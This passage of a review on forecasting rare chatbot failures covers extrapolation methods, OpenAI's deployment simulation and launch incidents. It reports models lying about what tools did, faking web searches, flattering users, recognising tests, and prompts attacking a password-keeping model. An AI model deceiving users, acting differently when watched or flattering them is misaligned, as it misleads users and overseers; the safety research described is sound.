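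Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above a threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel distribution by analogy with scaling laws, since trying more prompts is a little like training for longer. An analogy is a weak basis for a safety forecast, so the case for the method depends on its accuracy in tests.

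### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of three quantities. Worst-prompt risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%, so it counts only prompts that fail routinely. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n prompts once. It can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a bad answer. For example, 100,000 prompts with an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 each would give a 63% chance of at least one.

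The main tests used model-written prompts asking for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast worst-prompt risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of both without post-training. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts influence its forecast for the worst ones.

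The worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The table shows the average errors as factors, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Average error, Jones and colleagues' method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
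| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The average error was a factor of 50, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, because some of the others missed by enormous factors. Many of the probabilities were so tiny that this hardly mattered in practice, and the average absolute error for worst-prompt risk was below two percentage points. Larger tests also helped, with 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

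A forecast that is too low is the worse mistake for safety, because it gives the developer false confidence. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would be too low half the time, so theirs tends to be cautious. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that even if the value of Q is exactly right, the worst of n prompts exceeds it about 63% of the time, so a developer that wants a safe upper limit has to add a margin.

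Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling. A chatbot could give the same information in other words, so these probabilities understate the true danger. In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

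The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, for roles such as sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The method's estimates of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do in an open conversation.

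No forecast went more than about a thousandfold beyond its test. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line a millionfold. Jones and colleagues think this would need only slightly more extrapolation on the chart, but they could not check this because generating billions of prompts would cost too much. A line can look straight over three orders of magnitude and bend later, as the scaling trend for loss did when Hoffmann and colleagues trained larger models.

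### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Forecasts of this kind need an elicitation probability for every test prompt, which is the chance that the prompt produces a dangerous answer. Measuring a small probability by plain sampling requires many answers. For example, a developer needs about 100,000 answers to a single prompt to see a one-in-10,000 failure ten times.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers a test needs. They sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the same model, in which harmful answers are common. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They then add up these weights and divide by the total number of answers sampled. The result estimates the real model's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it gives a harmful answer.

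For example, suppose 20% of the unsafe version's answers to a prompt are harmful, compared with 0.01% of the real model's. Harmful answers then have an average weight of 1/2,000. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 would be harmful, and their weights would add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.01%, the real model's rate. A sample of 500 answers from the real model would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

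In their experiments, this method matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison excludes the rarest failures, because the researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers and left out prompts for which none of those answers was harmful. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which a sample of that size can't confirm. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which developers have but outside testers of a proprietary chatbot usually don't.

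Pernice and Aranguri report an even larger reduction in the number of attempts needed in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They also use a less safe version of the model, but they measure failure rates on a series of blends of that version and the original, then extend the trend to the original. Their test was easier than estimating a rate, because they only tried to predict which prompts with no harmful answer in 100 attempts would produce at least one in 100,000. The result comes from a single model with 4 billion parameters, and they warn that the trend may not hold elsewhere.

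*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys and adapts methods that researchers have borrowed from physics and chemistry to study even rarer failures. One method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, it may be possible to split a one-in-a-million event into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last. A few hundred samples per stage can then replace millions.

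In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They use very small models with one to four layers. Some older methods search for inputs that trigger the event and return an estimate of exactly zero when they find none, which a developer could easily mistake for proof of safety.

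In their comparison, their own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates counted for more. The Itakura–Saito loss, a common measure of error, penalizes an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high. When a failure would be catastrophic, a developer might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates and accept some needless delays.

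### When forecasts run too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum work out mathematically why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues are inaccurate. A line fitted to only ten scores gives a forecast that is too high on average, even if the true pattern is straight. This is partly because the fit treats the ten noisy scores as exact, which makes the forecast climb too steeply. The error is on the cautious side, and no change to the model can remove its cause.

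The forecast is too high if very high scores become rare faster than the line implies or if scores approach a ceiling, and it may be too low if very high scores become rare more slowly.

The most dangerous error occurs when a test misses a rare, high-risk type of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a game in which the model had to keep a password secret. Unusually effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. When the test missed them, the fitted line described only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast was too low.

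The researchers found a similar problem with prompts from real users. They took 85,601 toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how likely each was to make each of eleven open-weight models begin its reply with an offensive word. They then made forecasts for each model from 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where it was furthest off, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model.

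Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high, so developers cannot count on the method being cautious. The WildChat test was hard because it had fewer than half as many prompts as the smallest test Jones and colleagues used. It also looked at a mild harm, an offensive first word. Its forecasts did not consistently improve or worsen as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the worst factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next size up and 246 for the largest.

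Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and made the worst leaks far less likely. Their first attempt on WildChat prompts also improved the forecasts, but afterwards the models' replies to ordinary prompts were mostly asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left the replies normal. The first attempt is a good reason to check such a model with tests not used in its training, because a low risk score can mean that the model has stopped giving useful answers.

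### Uses that no test prompt represents

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts resemble the prompts real users will send. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but do not study what happens when it fails. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a kind of use that nobody thought of, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 10% of those conversations. The overall failure rate is then one in a million. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen real prompts has about a 3% chance of including this use at all. If it does, sampling many answers to each prompt will almost certainly expose the danger, so discovery is about ten times as likely as with one answer per prompt. But about 97% of such tests would miss it, and a test written by people who had never thought of the use would always miss it.

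A test can miss rare dangerous answers even when its prompts look like real ones on average. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. If two prompts in a million are extremely dangerous, they barely affect any average but determine the worst case for a service that receives a million prompts. In the password game, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the test contained only the mildest type of attack and the deployment contained the others.

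Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a harmful request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They then used some of the rewordings to accurately forecast the worst case among the rest. However, they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The result is good evidence that a test can predict the effect of new wordings, but it is not evidence about new kinds of request.

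Developers can reduce the mismatch by building tests from real conversations, or by releasing the model to a small group first and studying what they ask. Past conversations may still be a poor guide to a more capable model, because users will try things the old one could not do and attackers will adapt to the new one's defences. Some harms also develop over many messages. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their estimates do not cover a chatbot that comes to support a user's delusion over weeks of conversation.

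## How well tests before release predicted behaviour after it

A developer that already runs a chatbot can take realistic test prompts from its users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used such conversations to forecast new models' failure rates, and compares the forecasts with the rates after release. The forecasts caught most of the large changes, but overall they were no better than assuming no change.

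### Replaying real conversations

The method, deployment simulation, starts with recent conversations between users and the previous model. The researchers removed identifying information, picked user messages at random and kept each conversation up to the chosen message. The new model then wrote the next answer. For example, if a user had sent GPT-5.2 six messages about a family argument and the sixth was picked, GPT-5.4 would see the first five messages with GPT-5.2's answers, then reply to the sixth.

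A grading model flagged the simulated answers that showed each kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share flagged as their forecast. After release, they ran the same grader with the same instructions on the new model's real answers. An automated audit also searched the simulated answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the study made forecasts for the three later models. For GPT-5.4 the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate, help with violence or encouragement of a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task.

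Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts tested prediction, because the researchers worked out the others after the fact. They registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, before the release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they could not fit the forecasts to the results. But anyone deciding in March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set.

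### Large changes and small ones

OpenAI's usual tests include a set of hard prompts, which it collected because earlier models had failed on them. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with a simulation in 27 cases, covering nine content categories over three releases. In 13 of these cases, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in seven.

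Part of that gap comes from the extremism cases. The hard prompts drew no extremist answers from any of the models, so they gave no prediction in three cases, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those cases, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the hard prompts in seven. Neither method was much use in the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, as the simulation got eight directions right and the hard prompts got nine.

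The simulation got the direction of only one large change wrong. It predicted that sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, but the actual rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one user message and the answer to it.

Forecast and real rates for all three models had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the results, because the categories range from about one case per 100,000 turns to more than 300, and common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

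The table shows ten of those categories, in cases per 100,000 turns.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up information as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Pretending to search ("calculator hacking") | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
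| Encouraging unhealthy dependence on the chatbot | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The forecast for lying about tools was the strongest evidence for the method. The rate tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A developer that assumed the rate would stay the same would have greatly underestimated it.

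Over all 20 categories, though, the simulation had no advantage over that assumption. Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison as their main hypothesis before they looked at the results. They scored each forecast by how much probability it gave to the counts that occurred, the same idea as a language model's loss. The simulation scored better in 11 categories and worse in nine, and its average score was slightly worse. Their statistical test did not support the claim that the simulation was the better method (p = 0.66).

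The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation lost about as much on made-up information as it gained on lying about tools, and one bad forecast, for calculator hacking, accounts for nearly 90% of its overall deficit. The simulation came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in three of the nine where it had changed less. So the method seems most useful when something has gone wrong with a new model, but a developer doesn't know in advance whether that has happened.

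### Why one forecast was twenty times too low

Calculator hacking is a form of deception, first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2.

To find the cause of the error, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations that users had already had with it. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, because the model and the kinds of conversation were the same as in real use. Any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated product and the real one, such as how the tools responded. They then compared these results with the original simulation, which used conversations with GPT-5.2, to see how much of the error came from using older conversations.

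Most of the largest errors, including this one, came from differences between the simulated product and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate answers, which differed from ChatGPT's own, and they say they have since fixed it. This is fairly good news for the method, since software is easier to fix than a lack of information about future users. The researchers have not yet shown that the fix improved forecasts for a later ChatGPT model.

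Realistic simulation is harder for agents, which edit files and send requests as they work. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. Another model then tried to tell the real continuation of each session from the simulated one. With a basic setup, this judging model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model had aids including the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses.

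There is less evidence on how well the audit detects new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT over this period, and the audit would have found it before GPT-5.1 was released. But the researchers ran the audit in retrospect, and a single, fairly common behaviour is weak evidence of how well it works.

### What the simulation leaves out

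Most forecasts for dangerous content were too low. For GPT-5.4, they were too low in eight of the 11 content categories, including sexual content involving minors. The error for emotional dependence matters most for harm through conversation, because the simulation predicted a rate slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the real rate was about two and a half times GPT-5.2's. On a service with 50 million turns a day, the predicted rate would mean about 5,300 answers in this category each day, and the real rate about 16,000.

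The simulation also covers only some of OpenAI's traffic. It excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts and everything sent through other companies' products. People who want to hide what they are doing may well prefer temporary chats, so the misuse rate could be higher there. The check after release can't reveal this because it uses the same filtered traffic. It also uses the same grader, so if the grader misses half of all dangerous answers both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate.

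The same model's failure rates vary from week to week. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated its models' instructions during these periods. Williams and colleagues used a long stretch of past traffic and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

Even a simulation of a million conversations would usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, so estimating the rarest failures still requires the kind of extrapolation that Jones and colleagues proposed.

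Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried forecasting from the public WildChat collection, using 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 for each model. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better in a given category. That is better than guessing and might help an outside auditor decide what to look at first, but it is a poor basis for approving a release.

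Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently, which makes the results less reliable. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it classified as tests about 99% or more of the conversations from every ordinary test suite, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. The problem may be growing for ordinary tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

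### Risk that builds up over a conversation

Deployment simulation tests a single answer, often one late in a conversation. The old model wrote the earlier answers, so the test can't show where the new model would have led the conversation. If the new model agrees with users slightly more readily, each answer might look fine on its own, but after 20 answers the conversation might have gone in a very different direction.

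Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in early experiments. That may well be true of average rates over all ChatGPT traffic, most of which is presumably mundane, but it is less reassuring about the small group of users who are ill or in crisis.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, studied that group using simulated users. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a harmful belief or permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots from five companies, which made 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if Claude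 judged that the chatbot had failed.

A second model scored the answers for concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. The rise came earlier when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or to hear their condition glorified. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, some went wrong almost at once, and in others the chatbot recovered after giving concerning answers. A test of the first answer alone would have missed the gradual cases.

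Much of the harm came from behaviour that is normally welcome, such as warmth and encouragement, which can feed the confidence of someone in a manic episode. When the researchers replaced the vulnerable users with psychologically healthy ones who wanted the same six things, the scores were significantly lower.

These scores don't measure failure rates in real use, because the model playing the user had instructions to draw out a failure. Some of the rise in scores over a conversation must come from that model's growing pressure. The rule that ended conversations after a failure probably didn't cause the rise, since it removed the worst conversations early, which should have made later turns look safer on average.

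The grading is also imprecise. Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample of the answers, and their ratings correlated moderately with the model's (0.49). Pairs of clinicians agreed slightly less (0.41), so the imprecision is partly due to how hard the answers are to judge. The clinicians did find the simulated users believable, and called only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial.

Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Because one Claude model played the users and another graded the answers, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. They conclude that the shared developer doesn't explain Claude's lead, but they don't report retesting the other chatbots this way, so the size of the lead remains uncertain.

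Anthropic itself criticised single-prompt tests in a paper dated 13 November 2026. According to Business Standard, the paper recommends having one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so that each conversation can develop differently. In its example of a romance scam, each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore fails a model if any answer in the conversation is inappropriate.

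This stricter rule gives a much higher failure rate for the same model. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, about 18% of ten-turn conversations would fail. A failure rate per conversation can't be compared with the rates per turn in OpenAI's study unless the number of turns is known. The comparison also has to account for the tendency of failures to cluster in real conversations.

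The paper also criticises the use of refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score, but someone with suicidal thoughts may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Automated graders can make the opposite mistake, for instance by passing an answer because it contains a warning, even though harmful information follows.

Some developers already test longer conversations. In the system card for GPT-5.1, a published report on the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI said its tests before release were close to a "worst case". They typically used very long conversations in which an earlier model had already behaved badly. OpenAI contrasted these tests with measurements in live use, which show how common a problem is and how users' behaviour changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for two models released in October,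 includes a section on mental-health tests with simulated users.

### Known regressions that OpenAI released

Better forecasts help only if the developer acts on them. In the tests for users under 18 in OpenAI's October 2026 card, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.904 on sexual content, compared with 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. If the score is the share of acceptable answers, as in OpenAI's similar tests, the failure rate rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%. OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT's free and low-cost Go plans on 7 October, the day it published the card.

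The fall does not mean that teenagers would see six times as many such answers. Scores on chosen prompts can move in the opposite direction from rates in real use. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to hard prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real conversations rose by two-thirds. A large drop in a score is still a reason to investigate before release, for example by replaying conversations from teenagers' accounts.

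Safeguards around a model may catch some of its errors, but they need testing too. On 7 October, the watchdog Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections that OpenAI had announced in August. Its researchers posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* (2026) that clinical experts judged 201 of these prompts to need crisis resources. The share of answers that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. The share that offered any medical resource went from 77% to 74%, a difference that could be chance.

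Parents who link their account to their child's can also choose to receive alerts about dangerous conversations. The testers received only four over several weeks, some hours or days late. L.A. Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Raj adds that alerts work only after the accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that the testers used some accounts linked for less time and some linked for longer. The objection could explain many of the missing alerts, but it does not obviously explain the fall in hotline referrals, which come from the chatbot's own answers.

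OpenAI released another update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) compares the test results that OpenAI published that day with those for the version of 7 October. The new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures and did worse on the health tests.

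| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health questions) | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The 3.05-point fall on MentalHealthBench is probably real. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version, and if the old version's was similar, the fall is a little over twice the standard error of the difference.

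OpenAI had reasons to release the update anyway. Flattery is a safety problem, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update had shown, and the new version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna. Users were therefore getting a more accurate model than they had in August, but a less accurate one than they had three weeks earlier. A developer that always compares a new model with an older, weaker one can approve a series of small declines.

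OpenAI has also changed a model in response to a bad result. In the GPT-6.2 card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports adjusting how readily the two new models refuse high-risk requests, after tests showed that they had become worse at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. A rule that no safety score may fall would have forced a similar repair to GPT-6 Luna or blocked the October update. It would also have kept free users on the more flattering version until OpenAI could reduce the flattery without adding errors.

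## Harm and failed launches among deployed chatbots

A small drop in a chatbot's score on a mental-health test matters more if many people turn to it in a crisis. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show each of three kinds of warning sign. The shares are tiny, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, multiplied the shares by that figure to estimate how many people they represent.

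| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. Weekly figures also don't give a yearly total, because the same person can be counted in more than one week. If 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the total for the year could be anywhere from 560,000, if they are always the same people, to 29 million, if they are different people every week.

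To get these shares, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a warning sign, had outside clinicians review them, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations. OpenAI warns that false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the system is accurate, because the conditions are so rare.

False alarms could therefore inflate the figures for ChatGPT. If 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system caught them all but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others, it would report 0.07%. The system could also miss people who use euphemisms or hide their distress. The estimates are probably good enough to show that the numbers are large, but not to distinguish 300,000 people from 600,000.

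OpenAI also measured how often ChatGPT answered such users badly, before and after an update to GPT-5. It used live traffic and sets of more than 1,000 hard test conversations. The table shows its test scores as failure rates.

| Conversations about | Failures on the hard test, August version | Failures, October version | Fall on the hard test | Fall in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
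| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For suicide, the improvement on the hard test was about the same as in live use, but for the other two categories it was larger. OpenAI released the August version before emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies were part of its standard safety tests, and added them only with this update. It did not publish the failure rates in live use, so a 65% fall could be a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

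Williams and colleagues later gave such rates for some categories, but these describe the chatbot's answers, not its users' condition. Researchers still rely on the 2025 estimates for data on users. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients at a German clinic, relied on them in October 2026.

None of these figures shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and a service with 800 million users will include many people who have them. People may also use a chatbot because they are unwell. The German study cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, and someone who can't sleep during a manic episode has more hours to use one. The weekly share could be the same whether ChatGPT caused some of these crises, had no effect, or helped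 people who had nobody else to talk to.

The estimates do give an idea of how many vulnerable people a bad update could reach. Three launches show how such updates get through.

### Bing chat, February 2023

Microsoft (2023) announced a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release to the public until March. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), testers began red teaming GPT-4 without added safeguards in late summer 2022, then ran many rounds of red teaming on Bing itself. Microsoft admitted users from a waitlist to learn how people used and misused the product before opening it more widely.

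Within days of the launch, users reported that Bing had insulted them, lied to them or tried to manipulate them emotionally. In its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said more mildly that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers that did not fit its intended tone. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft had also not fully foreseen that some people would chat for entertainment, occasionally for two hours at a time.

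That week, 71% of users gave Bing's answers a thumbs up, so the ratings alone would have suggested a successful launch.

Microsoft mainly responded by capping the number of turns in a session, which made the fault harder to trigger but did not remove it from the model. Headlines collected by OnMSFT (2023), a Microsoft news site, show that the company was already loosening its restrictions by 21 February, two weeks after the launch.

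The limited preview, which included people in 169 countries, let Microsoft find the drift in long conversations before everyone had access. A much smaller group might have missed it, because few people talked to the chatbot for that long. Microsoft says it learned about the drift during the preview, so its red teamers had presumably kept their chats shorter or looked for other problems. The case is weak evidence about the effects of scaling, because the model, the product and its instructions were all new at once.

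### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is a cleaner case, because the underlying model stayed the same. OpenAI also documented it unusually well, publishing a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI did new post-training, which used several reward signals to score the model's answers on such things as accuracy, safety and whether users liked them. The relative weight of these signals affects how the finished chatbot behaves.

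The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past chats, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.85 to 0.66. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70. Two changes that each gave ratings 30% of the weight would pass if tested separately, but a model trained with both would learn to flatter.

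OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release:

- **Offline tests** of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good.
- **Safety tests** concentrated on malicious users, with some coverage of subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.
- **Staff experts** spent time talking with the model. Some thought that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
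- **An A/B test** gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Experts felt a vague unease, but the numbers were positive, and OpenAI relied on the numbers. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and had recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT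 had 500 million weekly users, and the faulty version had been in general use for three or four days.

The A/B test was misleading because it measured whether people liked the new version. It used thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, all of which flattery could improve. The model had also just trained on the same kind of ratings, so the test partly measured whether the training had worked. Adding more users would not have fixed these problems. If 55% of people prefer the new version, the result is about three standard errors above an even split with 1,000 comparisons and about 32 with 100,000. The larger test would establish the preference with far more certainty, but it still wouldn't measure whether the advice is good.

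A slower rollout might therefore have done little to reveal the problem, though fewer people would have received the update if OpenAI had kept it at 1% of users until Sunday. The users in the A/B test already had the update, and their feedback had been only positive. OpenAI would have needed to measure the model's agreement with bad ideas, or take its experts' unease more seriously, to find a reason to stop during a small first stage.

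The earlier of the two accounts attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, which makes the episode look like a training mistake. The fuller account adds that some experts had doubts and that OpenAI released the update anyway. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even without firm measurements, add sycophancy tests, and sometimes test updates with volunteers first. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

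### Grok's extremist posts, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without being prompted to, and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

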